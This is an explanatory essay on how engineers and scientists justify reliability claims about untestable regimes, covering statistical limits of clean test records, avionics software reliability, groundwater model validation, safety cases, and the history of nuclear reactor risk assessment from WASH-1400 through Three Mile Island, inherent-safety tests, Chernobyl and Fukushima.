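# How engineers and scientists justify claims about regimes they cannot test before deployment

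## What makes a regime untestable, and how much testing can show

A regime is a range of conditions under which a system behaves in a characteristic way. A nuclear reactor is in one regime during normal operation and in another when its core is melting. A regime is untestable if nobody can try it in full before making the decision that depends on it. Engineers and scientists still have to make claims about such regimes, because somebody must decide whether to license the reactor, launch the spacecraft or allow the experiment. The same difficulty arises in current arguments about superintelligence, meaning AI systems far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work.

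In 1972 the physicist Alvin Weinberg, then director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, introduced the term "trans-scientific" in *Science and Trans-Science*. The term describes questions of fact that scientists can state in their own terms but science cannot answer.

One of Weinberg's examples starts from high-dose experiments showing that about 30 roentgens of X-rays double the mutation rate in mice. If the effect shrinks in proportion to the dose, then 150 millirems, close to the yearly dose that standard-setting bodies then accepted for the public, would raise the rate by half a percent. Testing this directly would take about 8 billion mice at the 95% confidence level, or 195 million at 60%. The numbers are so large because mutations also occur without radiation, and the experiment has to distinguish a tiny excess from chance variation. Reducing the dose by a given factor increases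 the number of mice needed by roughly the square of that factor. A dose some 30 times higher therefore needs about a thousand times fewer mice, which fits Weinberg's figure of about 10 million for five rems. Even then, scientists would have to argue from mice to people. The assumption that the effect is proportional to dose was still in dispute decades later, when the American Nuclear Society (2012), a professional body, invited its readers to reconsider it for low doses.

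The other example is the very improbable accident. Analysts can estimate the chance of a reactor catastrophe by drawing a tree of component failures and combining the failure rates of individually tested parts, an approach that grew into probabilistic risk assessment. Weinberg distrusted the estimates because they were so small, around one in 10 million per reactor per year, and because nobody could prove that the tree included every way a reactor could fail. Checking such an estimate directly would mean building perhaps 1,000 reactors and running them for 10,000 years. Even those 10 million reactor-years would settle little, because the expected number of accidents at the estimated rate is one, and there is a 37% chance of seeing none.

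For the same machine, physics can often settle what would happen if a failure occurred but leave open how likely that failure is. According to Weinberg, all experts agreed that if every safety rod in a boiling water reactor failed just as the turbine tripped, the result would be a catastrophe unless the plant had further countermeasures. They disagreed about whether all the rods could ever fail together.

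The category also included the behaviour of individual people and value judgements about which research deserves money. A letter to the journal *Minerva*, also headed *Science and Trans-Science*, called for a finer distinction between questions that science inherently cannot answer and questions it cannot answer yet. This distinction seems right, and it matters for decisions because waiting helps only with the second kind.

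### Why a test may be unavailable

At least six obstacles can make a regime untestable. The trial may be too dangerous, as with melting the core of a power reactor near a city. The event may be too rare to observe in the time available. The trial may take too long. Large dams and bridges can serve for a century, and Weinberg remarked that it makes little sense to wait for a prototype's weaknesses to appear before building the next one. A treaty or moratorium may forbid a trial that is technically feasible, as with nuclear explosions. The trial may be physically impossible, as with a complete Mars landing on Earth, where no chamber can combine Martian gravity with Martian air. Finally, the system may not exist yet.

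Some obstacles to testing change over time. Governments can lift a ban, and a system that does not exist today may exist next year, at which point some tests become possible and others turn out to be too dangerous. Cost also limits testing. Manufacturers customarily build a full-scale prototype of a jet engine and use it to find and fix problems, but a full-scale prototype of the Aswan Dam would have been too expensive.

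A problem is one-shot if a serious failure removes the chance to try again, which is different from being untestable before deployment. A parachute is a one-shot problem for a skydiver, but the maker can drop the same canopy with a dummy hundreds of times through the same air. No test before service can establish the failure rates that regulators have in mind for critical airliner software, but after a fatal crash investigators can look for the fault and the rest of the fleet can be repaired. So an argument that a technology allows only one attempt does not show that it is untestable beforehand, or vice versa.

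### What a clean record shows

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that still fits a clean record reasonably well, set this chance to 5% and solve:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n trials without a failure is p ≈ 3/n. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials would be less than 5%.

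Under what statisticians call the rule of three, an operation that has been done 100 times in a row without a death could still have a death rate of 3%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a reminder written for doctors, credits the rule to a 1983 paper by the Canadian statistician Hanley and recommends it to surgeons in particular. The rule also works for continuous running, with hours in place of trials.

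For a computer that controls an aircraft, the usual target for a catastrophic failure is less than one in a billion hours of flight. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, this figure comes from accident rates. Aircraft systems accounted for about four accidents in every 10 million hours, a tenth of the total. The safety objective became fewer than one in 10 million hours for all systems together. Dividing that allowance among an assumed 100 potentially fatal failure conditions leaves one in a billion hours for each. By the rule of three, showing that software meets the target takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A thousand computers running day and night would need about 340 years, and any failure would restart the count because the repaired program is a new program.

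Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that even meeting this target leaves about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and that each aircraft has many critical systems. They also point out that the official American figure excluded software faults. The standard for certifying avionics software set no numerical target, on the ground that no available method could support one, and instead gave guidelines on good practice and documentation. Littlewood and Strigini find this unsatisfactory because, if the billion-hour figure comes from an analysis of risk to the aircraft, it has to cover every cause of failure, including design mistakes.

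Butler and Finelli, two engineers at NASA's Langley Research Center, reached a similar conclusion the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A tester running one copy should expect to wait about 1.14 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the expected wait is 114 years, and a single observed failure would still give a very imprecise estimate of the failure rate.

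A forecast makes the limit easier to feel than a bound does. Littlewood and Strigini used Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it on the evidence. For an observer who begins in a particular kind of complete ignorance and then sees t₀ hours without failure, the chance of a further t hours without failure is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000. To be 95% confident of the next 1,000 hours, an observer needs to have seen 19,000 hours without failure. An observer with no other knowledge who wants even odds of a billion hours without failure has to watch a billion hours first.

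Other knowledge does help, and the conclusion then depends heavily on the choice of prior. Littlewood and Strigini show that an observer who wants a median of a million hours to failure, but can test for only a thousand, essentially has to believe in the million hours before the test begins. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, object to claiming ignorance for different reasons. Different "uninformative" priors can give conflicting advice when there are no failures, and a cautious upper bound can do harm if someone later uses it as a best estimate in a decision. They recommend putting all available information into the prior. That is good advice, though it shifts the argument from the test to the grounds for the prior.

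### Attempts to get round the limit

Tracking how quickly a program improves as its faults are repaired does not make the testing short enough to be practical. Butler and Finelli tried this using records from an earlier experiment with six programs. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 to less than 0.001 over six repairs. They fitted a straight line on a logarithmic scale and extended it to the aircraft requirement, which it reached after 23 repairs. Waiting for the 23rd bug to appear would take about 340,000 years of running. Across the six programs, the estimated waits ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These estimates assume that the trend continues far outside the measured range.

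Testing finds the bugs that cause frequent failures early, so further testing improves reliability more slowly. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error roughly once in 5,000 years of execution.

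Redundancy is the standard answer for hardware. If three computers vote, and each fails independently once in a million runs, two will fail together only about three times in a million million. This calculation is less reliable for software, because programs written by separate teams tend to fail on the same hard inputs. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than independence allows. Testers can't easily rule out such shared failures. Suppose each of three versions fails once in 100,000 hours, and shared failures occur once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would most likely show no shared failure, and engineers who assumed independence would calculate that the system was more than 300 times safer than it was.

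Some systems are exceptions because they act so seldom that a tester can run through their whole working life quickly. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system that takes one input a day, and needs a tenth of a second to test each one, would get through the required trials in 1.3 years. They treated such systems as outside their subject, and thought that slower systems usually also take longer to test. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, and that where they can, those who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. He does not expect quantification to be practical everywhere.

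Designers can also require less reliability from the part they cannot test. Under British nuclear guidelines of the early 1990s, assessors could never assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so separate equipment had to provide the rest of the protection. By the rule of three, supporting a claim of one failure in 10,000 demands takes about 30,000 test demands without a failure, which is laborious but feasible.

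Faster computers have since moved the limits of testing. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) judged their basic message still valid, but granted that it was now practical to simulate very long tests. Confidence in the results then depends on the simulator and on the program that decides whether each answer was correct. The two also complained that readers had wrongly credited them with setting a fixed numerical limit on what can be claimed. How much anyone can claim depends on the system, the evidence about it and what is known about similar systems.

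### From the test to the regime

The arithmetic so far assumes that the test reproduces the conditions of use. Littlewood and Strigini put this as a requirement that test cases be statistically representative of the inputs the system will meet in operation. Even small departures matter. The same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and they knew of no way to measure how demanding an environment is, which would be needed to convert one site's result into the other's. A billion failure-free hours of level flight put no bound on the failure rate in a stall. For an untestable regime, the mismatch is unavoidable. However long the test record is, it includes no full trials inside the regime, so n is zero and the 3/n formula gives no bound.

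People fill the gap with a transfer premise, the assumption that what they observed in a partial test or a similar system also holds in the untested regime. Unfavourable results depend on this premise as much as favourable ones. Weinberg recounts that when small-scale experiments at Idaho Falls cast doubt on the emergency cooling of American power reactors, experts in the field severely challenged them. A poor result on a small rig is evidence against a large reactor only if the relevant behaviour carries over to the larger size.

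People who cannot run the full test draw on some mixture of the following.

- A partial test tries a component, a smaller model or a milder condition.
- Theory predicts the untried regime from laws or models that have held up elsewhere.
- A natural analogue is a process in nature that has already run something close to the feared experiment, such as cosmic rays striking planets.
- A margin is the distance between the conditions a system is likely to meet and the point at which it fails, as when an engineer unsure of a new alloy makes the part thicker than seems necessary.
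- Containment limits what a failure can reach, whatever caused it.
- A track record shows how similar systems, or earlier products of the same methods, have fared.
- Expert judgement covers what remains, and Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, think it will always have a part, because much of the uncertainty lies in what people know about the system.

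These methods do not work equally well everywhere. Margins suit steel because more load brings a beam steadily closer to breaking. Littlewood and Strigini observe that software usually lacks any such measure of stress and fails on unusual combinations of events. Track records are limited by small samples. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and the observer again starts from ignorance, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten therefore leave a one-in-twelve chance of failure, even assuming the new product resembles the old ones.

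Nobody can bury nuclear waste at Yucca Mountain in Nevada and wait out the thousands of years for which it stays dangerous, so the case for a repository there relied on computer models of rock and groundwater. Officials wanted those models "verified". *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994), written with such problems in mind, argues that verification, in the sense of showing something to be true, is possible only in a closed system such as a mathematical proof, where the people using the symbols fix everything that matters. A groundwater model is open because it needs values for the rock between the boreholes, which nobody has measured. Drilling enough holes to measure them all could change how water flows through the rock.

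Agreement with observation does not verify a model of an open system, because two quite different models can produce the same output, and two errors inside one model can cancel. Concluding that a model is true because its predictions were right is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. If rain keeps me at home, finding me at home does not prove that it is raining. Agreement does provide confirmation, which comes in degrees. Laboratory tests, field tests and natural analogues all supply it, and Oreskes and colleagues hold that a model earns more support when it succeeds in many different settings, including settings unlike the one it is for.

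This logical argument applies to every empirical claim, including the claim that a well-built bridge will stand tomorrow, so it cannot by itself distinguish a risky model from a sound one. The record of past forecasts is more useful. In a note, Oreskes and colleagues report a review of five studies in which hydrologists compared a model's predictions with what later happened. None of the five models had predicted accurately, although models of this sort often matched past data well. Typically the modellers had the wrong conceptual model of the system, or conditions changed unexpectedly. *The conceptualization model problem*, a later groundwater study, found on admittedly limited data that new observations overturned the conceptual model in 20–30% of analyses.

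Some of the disagreement is over the word "validation". Konikow and Bredehoeft (1992), in *Ground-water models cannot be validated*, wanted hydrologists to drop the term, while Rykiel (1996) found ecologists split between those who thought validation essential and those who thought it impossible. A regulator can do without the term but needs to know which observations support the model and how far the regime in question is from them.

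Many industries now set this out in a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the format's formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965, and AI developers have recently adopted the term. A safety case is useful for untestable regimes because its writers must state the steps from evidence to conclusion, including transfer premises, so reviewers can challenge them, but it does not create evidence. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that a good record for the development process, followed by a long clean test of the product, justifies somewhat but not dramatically more confidence than the test alone. Feakins and colleagues also warn of "paper safety", in which the document is used to approve a system without real scrutiny.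 They want work on the safety case to begin with the design and continue until the system goes out of service.

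## Reactor accidents

A nuclear reactor keeps producing heat after it is shut down. The chain reaction ends within seconds, but the radioactive fragments in the fuel keep decaying. At first they give off a few per cent of full power, enough to melt the core if nothing carries the heat away. Nobody has deliberately melted the core of a full-size power station to study the result. Regulators have mostly relied on calculated probabilities and on experiments with smaller systems, although a few unusual designs have allowed engineers to test part of the accident on the real reactor.

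### Building a probability from parts

Weinberg distrusted the tiny probabilities that probabilistic risk assessments produce. Analysts begin such an assessment by drawing an event tree. The tree starts from one failure, such as a broken pipe, and branches wherever a safety system could work or fail, so that each path is a possible accident.

Suppose a large cooling pipe breaks once in 10,000 years of operation. Emergency cooling then fails once in 1,000 times, and when it does, the containment building fails to hold in the radioactivity once in 100 times. If the failures are independent, the yearly chance of all three is

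1/10,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000

The figure for the cooling system would come from a fault tree, which starts from the failure of a system and works back to the component faults that could cause it. Suppose the system has two pumps, either of which is enough, and each fails to start once in 100 times, so that both fail once in 10,000 times. If both draw their water through a single valve that sticks once in 1,000 times, the system fails about 1.1 times in 1,000. A designer can see from this that a second valve would help a great deal, while a third pump would make almost no difference.

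The multiplication goes wrong when one event causes several of the failures. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. In the example, suppose that whatever disables the cooling also disables the containment a tenth of the time. The chance that containment fails, given that cooling has failed, is then

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109

instead of 0.01, and the yearly chance of a release rises from one in a billion to about 11 in a billion. No component has become less reliable. A worse case is an earthquake that breaks the pipe and knocks out both systems at once. If such an earthquake comes once in a million years, it makes the total a thousand times larger than the original estimate, and no amount of testing pumps and valves separately would reveal it.

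### The Reactor Safety Study and its reviewers

Before anyone had built such trees for a reactor, the official accident probabilities were expert opinions. In 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission polled experts and estimated the probability of the worst accident, which might kill 3,400 people, at roughly one in a million per reactor per year. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the commission admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact figure.

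In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission asked Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to direct a full calculation of the risk from reactor accidents. The work took three years, 70 person-years of labor and about four million dollars. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission published it in 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study*, often known by its report number, WASH-1400. Rasmussen's team screened thousands of accident paths and estimated the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. The team expected most melts to kill nobody outside the plant. It estimated that 100 reactors together would have an accident killing 1,000 or more people about once in a million years, roughly as often as a meteorite would kill that many in an American city.

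By then, American reactors of the relevant types had run for about 200 reactor-years without melting any fuel. By the 3/n rule, that record alone supports only an upper bound of about one in 67 per reactor-year. The claimed rate was 300 times lower, so support for the difference had to come from the calculation. The team estimated that the probabilities in its charts of deaths could be too high or too low by a factor of five. It conceded that nobody could prove the list of accident sequences was complete, but thought an important omission unlikely.

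Critics were unconvinced, and in 1977 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. The group's *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) endorsed event trees and fault trees as sound methods. The group could not tell whether the core-melt estimate was too high or too low, but it was certain that the stated error bounds were too narrow, because the data were thin, some of the statistics were wrong and common-cause failures were inadequately treated. Lewis agreed on television, in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, that the findings might be right but that there was no way to measure whether they were.

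The reviewers' best example was the March 1975 cable fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. It disabled several safety systems that were supposed to be independent, partly because the builders had broken the rules for keeping cables apart. Seven of the reactor's eleven pressure relief valves failed early. The other four failed after five and a half hours, leaving only a small pump, meant for another purpose, to supply water.

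Rasmussen's team later estimated that the last four valves had had a 63% chance of failing sooner, when the core was hotter. They treated the failure time as random, with an average of five and a half hours. Their formula was suitable for random failures, but these valves ran on compressed air from a shared tank and had stopped when it was empty. Lewis and colleagues compared the calculation to watching a car travel 250 miles on a full tank and calculating a 15% chance that it will travel 500 on the next one.

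The study also contained errors that overstated the risk. For example, it gave operators little credit for improvising, which is how the Browns Ferry staff saved their reactor. The reviewers had no way to weigh these errors against the ones that understated the risk. One reviewer, the physicist Frank von Hippel, went further and doubted that the method could ever give high confidence in a core-melt rate well below the limit set by operating experience.

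An industry reply, *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, concluded that the study was too optimistic by a factor of less than four, if at all, and was more likely too pessimistic. The NRC sided with its reviewers. In a January 1979 policy statement, it withdrew any endorsement of the study's executive summary and said it no longer considered the overall risk figure reliable, but it supported wider use of the method where the data were good enough.

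### Three Mile Island

Ten weeks later, on 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The emergency cooling started automatically, but the operators cut its flow back because an instrument reading misled them into thinking the system was too full. About half the core melted. The containment held, and the expected effects on public health were too small to measure.

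The Three Mile Island accident helped the reputation of Rasmussen's study. Regulators had concentrated on sudden ruptures of the largest pipes, but his team had found that small leaks and human error contributed heavily to the risk. Lewis and colleagues had complained the year before the accident that the NRC's research and regulation did not reflect this finding. Thomas Wellock's *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short history by the NRC's historian, credits the accident with saving risk assessment when it seemed finished.

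The Three Mile Island accident also exposed a weakness that the reviewers had pointed out, which is that operators can make an accident much worse in ways that are hard to analyse. A fault tree can easily include a pump that does not start, but it is much harder to list the occasions on which trained people will turn down a working system because they have misunderstood what is happening. Operators had made the same mistake in 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where the same kind of valve stuck open and they cut back the emergency water. That reactor was at low power and suffered no damage, and the operators at Three Mile Island were not warned about the incident.

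Risk assessment then returned in a more modest role. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a draft of a successor study in 1987 and substantially changed both the analysis and the report after outside review, which it admitted it had handled badly for the first study. Analysts also began to use the trees to judge the importance of real faults. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* explains that if inspectors find an emergency pump has been broken for six months, analysts can set its chance of working to zero and calculate how much the risk of core damage rose. An error that inflates the risk estimates equally with and without the working pump has little effect on this comparison.

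### Experiments on smaller systems

To use an event tree, engineers need to know how often emergency cooling starts and whether it works once it does. Whether it works is a question of physics. In the early Idaho experiments that troubled the experts Weinberg described, most of the emergency water ran out through the broken pipe instead of reaching the electrically heated core.

The United States built the Loss-of-Fluid Test facility, or LOFT, a 50-megawatt nuclear reactor in Idaho, to study what happens when a reactor loses its coolant. It had about one-sixtieth the volume of a commercial plant, and its core was just under half the usual height. In the first large-break test with a nuclear core, in December 1978, the operators ran the reactor at about half power and opened valves to simulate the rupture of a main pipe. The metal cladding around the fuel reached roughly 520°C, far below the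 regulatory limit of 1,204°C. Water had flowed back through the core within seconds and cooled it, which the computer codes had not predicted.

Although the result was better than predicted, the prediction was still wrong, and engineers wanted to know whether a large plant would behave the same way. Part of the early cooling depended on how the pumps slowed down. When experimenters made the pumps slow much faster in a 1982 test, the early cooling disappeared and the cladding reached about 800°C. Others asked whether the temperature sensors welded to the outside of the fuel rods had acted as cooling fins and kept the fuel cooler than it would otherwise have been. In the last LOFT test, in July 1985, experimenters let an insulated bundle of fuel overheat until parts of it melted.

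Nobody can remove the problem of size by careful design. Two ratios that matter for moving water are the Froude number, which compares its momentum with gravity, and the Reynolds number, which compares its momentum with its viscosity. For speed v, length L, gravity g and kinematic viscosity ν, they are

Froude = v / √(gL)

Reynolds = vL / ν

Water in a quarter-size reactor model must flow at half the full-scale speed to preserve the ratio of inertia to gravity (the Froude number), but at four times that speed to preserve the ratio of inertia to viscosity (the Reynolds number). A model that uses the same water under the same gravity can't match both. Boiling, condensation, heat loss and the formation of bubbles and droplets add many more ratios to match.

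A scaled-down model of a reactor cannot keep every ratio of the full plant, so designers choose which to keep. They commonly build the model at full height, with the same power per unit volume as the plant, so that gravity drives the water as it would in the plant and events take as long. Only the width is reduced. A large test loop in Japan has full height and one forty-eighth of the volume of a commercial plant, so its vessels are about one-seventh as wide. They have about seven times as much wall for each litre of water, so the walls absorb or release too much heat. Experimenters can correct for this with insulation and heaters, but the corrections also depend on calculations.

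The most convincing way to check whether results from small models held at full size was to build one part of the reactor at full size. In the 1980s German engineers at Mannheim built a full-scale copy of the upper part of a reactor vessel and of the ring-shaped gap through which emergency water runs down to the core. It had no nuclear fuel, so they injected steam and water to imitate what a core would produce. In narrow models the rising steam had tended to hold back the water all the way round the gap. In the full-size gap the steam rose on one side while water fell on the other, and more water got through than the small tests had suggested. The assumption that the small-scale results would carry over had been wrong in the safe direction, which nobody could have known from the small models alone.

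Computer codes connect the experiments to the plant. From 1974 American rules dealt with the codes' errors by requiring deliberately pessimistic assumptions. In 1988 the NRC began to accept realistic calculations as well, provided the applicant estimated their uncertainty. Analysts rank the physical processes that matter, compare the code with tests at several sizes, and give each uncertain input a range. They then run the code many times with inputs drawn at random from those ranges. With 59 runs, the chance that every result falls below the true 95th percentile of the code's output is

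0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048

so the highest of the 59 temperatures is a 95% confident upper bound on that percentile. This is the same arithmetic as for a clean test record, and it has a similar limitation. The bound describes what the code would produce if all the ranges were right. If the code leaves out a process, 59 runs leave it out 59 times.

### Reactors that can go through the accident

Some reactor designs allow more direct evidence. Experimental Breeder Reactor II (EBR-II) was a research power plant in Idaho that produced about 60 megawatts of heat and was cooled by liquid sodium. Its fuel and structure expanded as they warmed, which let more neutrons escape and weakened the chain reaction. If this effect was strong enough, the reactor would shut itself down when cooling failed.

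On 3 April 1986, staff at the EBR-II reactor ran two tests from full power with the automatic shutdown disabled. In the first, they stopped the pumps that moved sodium through the core, and in the second, they cut off the system that carried the heat away. According to *Results and implications of the EBR-II inherent safety demonstration tests*, the reactor shut down both times without control rods or any action by the operators. The temperature changes were mild, as predicted, and nothing was damaged.

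The staff had worked up to the full test in steps. In June 1984 they stopped the pumps with the control rods going in normally. Over the following year they made small changes to temperatures and flows and used the measurements to check their model of the feedback. Each step tested the model they used to predict the next. This was possible because the feared conditions differed only in degree from milder ones, and because nothing irreversible would happen if a step went slightly wrong.

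High-temperature gas-cooled reactors spread their fuel thinly through ceramic-coated particles and graphite, so that heat from radioactive decay can escape through the reactor walls. Germany's small AVR reactor was the first to undergo a simulated loss-of-coolant accident. *Preparation, Conduct, and Experimental Results of the AVR Loss-of-Coolant Accident Simulation Test* (Krüger, Bergerfurth and colleagues, 1991) describes it as the only nuclear power plant ever deliberately exposed to loss-of-coolant conditions without emergency cooling.

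China ran a similar test at commercial scale in August and September 2023. The HTR-PM plant in Shandong has two reactors, each rated at 250 megawatts of heat. The operators ran each in turn at 200 megawatts and cut the power supply, which stopped the helium blowers and the water pumps. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024) report that both reactors cooled down without active intervention. They reached stable temperatures in about a day and a half, according to NucNet. The reactors can cool this way mainly because their power density is low, at about 3.2 megawatts per cubic metre. Power Magazine's *Nuclear Milestone* puts this at a thirtieth of the density in a commercial pressurized water reactor.

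The designers say the tests confirmed that inherently safe commercial reactors exist. Dong (2025), in *Featured article on Nature Communications*, recalls that Weinberg had said such reactors would mark a "second nuclear era". *The pebble bed reactor at the Shidaowan nuclear power plant*, by Germany's reactor safety organisation GRS, instead uses the phrase "inherently safe characteristics", which is the better description. The control rods went in during the Chinese tests, unlike those at EBR-II, and the operators kept the helium pressure under control. At full rated power, there would have been a quarter more decay heat to remove. GRS relies on calculation for an accident in which the helium escapes. Air entering through two simultaneous leaks could damage the core, and water entering from the steam generator could speed up the chain reaction and corrode the graphite.

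These tests nearly remove the need for the transfer premise for one accident, but not for others. They were possible only because the designers already had good reason to expect success. Nobody would run the same test on an ordinary water-cooled reactor, where failure would mean a meltdown.

### Chernobyl and Fukushima

Twenty-three days after the EBR-II tests, operators at Unit 4 of the Chernobyl plant in Soviet Ukraine ran a safety test of their own, to find out whether a turbine that was slowing down could power the cooling pumps until the diesel generators started. Unlike EBR-II, where rising temperatures slowed the chain reaction, this reactor had a chain reaction that could speed up when its cooling water boiled.

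The emergency shutdown also had a flaw. The control rods had graphite sections attached below the part that absorbs neutrons. When a fully withdrawn rod began to descend, the graphite first pushed out water at the bottom of the core. Because water absorbs more neutrons than graphite, power there rose for a few seconds before it fell. With nearly all the rods withdrawn and the reactor at low power, as at Chernobyl on the night of 26 April 1986, pressing the shutdown button could cause a power surge.

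An accident at the Leningrad plant in 1975 had already damaged fuel in a reactor of the same type as Chernobyl's and drawn attention to its instability. In 1983 physicists starting up a reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania measured the rise in power when the control rods went in. According to *INSAG-7*, the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group's revised account of the Chernobyl accident (1992), the chief designer told the other plants about the effect and promised changes but did not make them, and the plants did not adopt the recommended restrictions. People apparently assumed that the dangerous conditions would never arise. The group's first account, in 1986, had put most of the blame on the operators.

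A cheap, safe partial test had found the flaw in Chernobyl's reactor design more than two years before the accident, so Chernobyl is a poor example of a danger that only an accident could reveal. The test result did not reliably reach the people who could act on it, partly because of Soviet secrecy. After the accident, engineers changed the rods and the fuel, and reactors of this type continued to run for decades.

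The accident at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan on 11 March 2011 was the largest common-cause failure so far. An earthquake cut off the outside electricity, and then a tsunami of about 14 metres hit the plant, whose defences were designed for less than six. The tsunami disabled 12 of the site's 13 emergency diesel generators, along with much of the switchgear and some of the batteries. If the generators had failed independently, each with a 1 in 100 chance, the chance of losing those 12 together would have been one in a trillion trillion. The surviving generator, which was cooled by air instead of seawater, kept two reactors safe, but all three reactors that had been running melted down. In 2008 the plant's owner had made a trial calculation that gave a tsunami over 15 metres high, but it had not yet acted on the result.

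### Counting the meltdowns

By the mid-2020s, the world's power reactors had run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. At the rate estimated in the Reactor Safety Study, one core melt would be expected in that time. The gap between that figure and the actual record depends on what one counts.

| What is counted | Core melts | Reactor-years (approx.) | Rate per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| US water-cooled plants, to March 1979 | 1 | 400 | 1 in 400 |
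| US water-cooled plants, to the mid-2020s | 1 | 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| World, accidents (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima) | 3 | 20,000 | 1 in 6,700 |
| World, reactors melted in those accidents | 5 | 20,000 | 1 in 4,000 |
| World, adding three earlier or smaller partial melts | 8 | 20,000 | 1 in 2,500 |

The last row adds accidents at the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit, where some fuel melted in 1966, and at two gas-cooled reactors at Saint-Laurent in France, in 1969 and 1980. Rasmussen's team had not studied any of these reactor types, or Chernobyl's. Only two accidents caused releases that forced large numbers of people from their homes, a rate of one in 10,000.

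If the true rate of core melts were one in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of a melt within the first 400 American reactor-years would have been about 2%. This counts against the estimate but does not refute it. *Evaluation of the Three Mile Island accident in the context of WASH-1400* judged the accident consistent with the WASH-1400 study's figure for a release of that kind, which is not the same as the chance of a melt. *WASH-1400* (1981), an article that compared the study with three pools of experience, one of which included US Navy reactors, concluded that the core-melt figure could not be an underestimate.

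World experience since then makes that conclusion look too strong. With one melt expected, the chance of five or more independent melts is about 0.4%. But the three at Fukushima had a single cause, which leaves three separate accidents, and the chance of three or more is about 8%. Three accidents in 20,000 reactor-years are compatible, at the usual 95% level, with any rate between about one in 32,000 and one in 2,300 per reactor-year. That range includes both the original estimate and one eight times worse. Half a century of operation has ruled out the most pessimistic views of reactor safety, but it provides very little evidence about rates well below one in a million a year, such as the one Westinghouse calculated for its AP1000 reactor.

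### Whether such reliability can be known

John Downer, who studies technology and risk at the University of Bristol, argues in *Rational Accidents* (2024) that nobody can establish reliability of this order before a system has been in service for a very long time. He begins, as Butler and Finelli did for aircraft software, by arguing that the required failure rates are too low to test. He adds that the calculations used in place of tests depend on judgements about which failures are possible, which are independent, and whether a test resembles the real conditions closely enough. Experts usually make these judgements well, but they must be almost perfect for a technology that has to fail less than once in a million years, and reasonable beliefs that turned out to be false have caused many engineering accidents. In 1988 a large part of the cabin roof tore off an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 in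 flight, although its designers had good reason to think that a crack in the skin would open only a small flap.

Airliners are extraordinarily reliable, according to Downer, because manufacturers change their designs slowly, the aircraft fly tens of millions of hours a year, and manufacturers have learned from a long series of crashes. Reactors have run for far fewer hours, their designs vary more, and they have had only a handful of severe accidents, so their builders have had less chance to find out which of their beliefs were wrong.

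Downer's earlier article, *Disowning Fukushima* (2014), examines how defenders of risk assessment explained the accident. Some held that the calculations had not really failed, because no one had claimed the plant could withstand such a wave. Some thought the error was peculiar to Japan or to old reactors, or blamed people who had not followed the rules. Others accepted that the methods had been flawed but said they had since been fixed. Each explanation may be partly right, but Downer objects that, used together, they allow people to stay confident in the next calculation after any accident.

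George Apostolakis, an engineer who later served as an NRC commissioner, argues in *How Useful Is Quantitative Risk Assessment?* (2004) that responsible agencies never base decisions on risk estimates alone. The probabilities express the analysts' state of knowledge, and regulators weigh them alongside safety margins and multiple barriers that do not depend on the calculation. Apostolakis concedes that the method handles human behaviour, software and organisational culture poorly. It is most useful for finding and ranking accident sequences that designers had missed, as Rasmussen's team did with small leaks.

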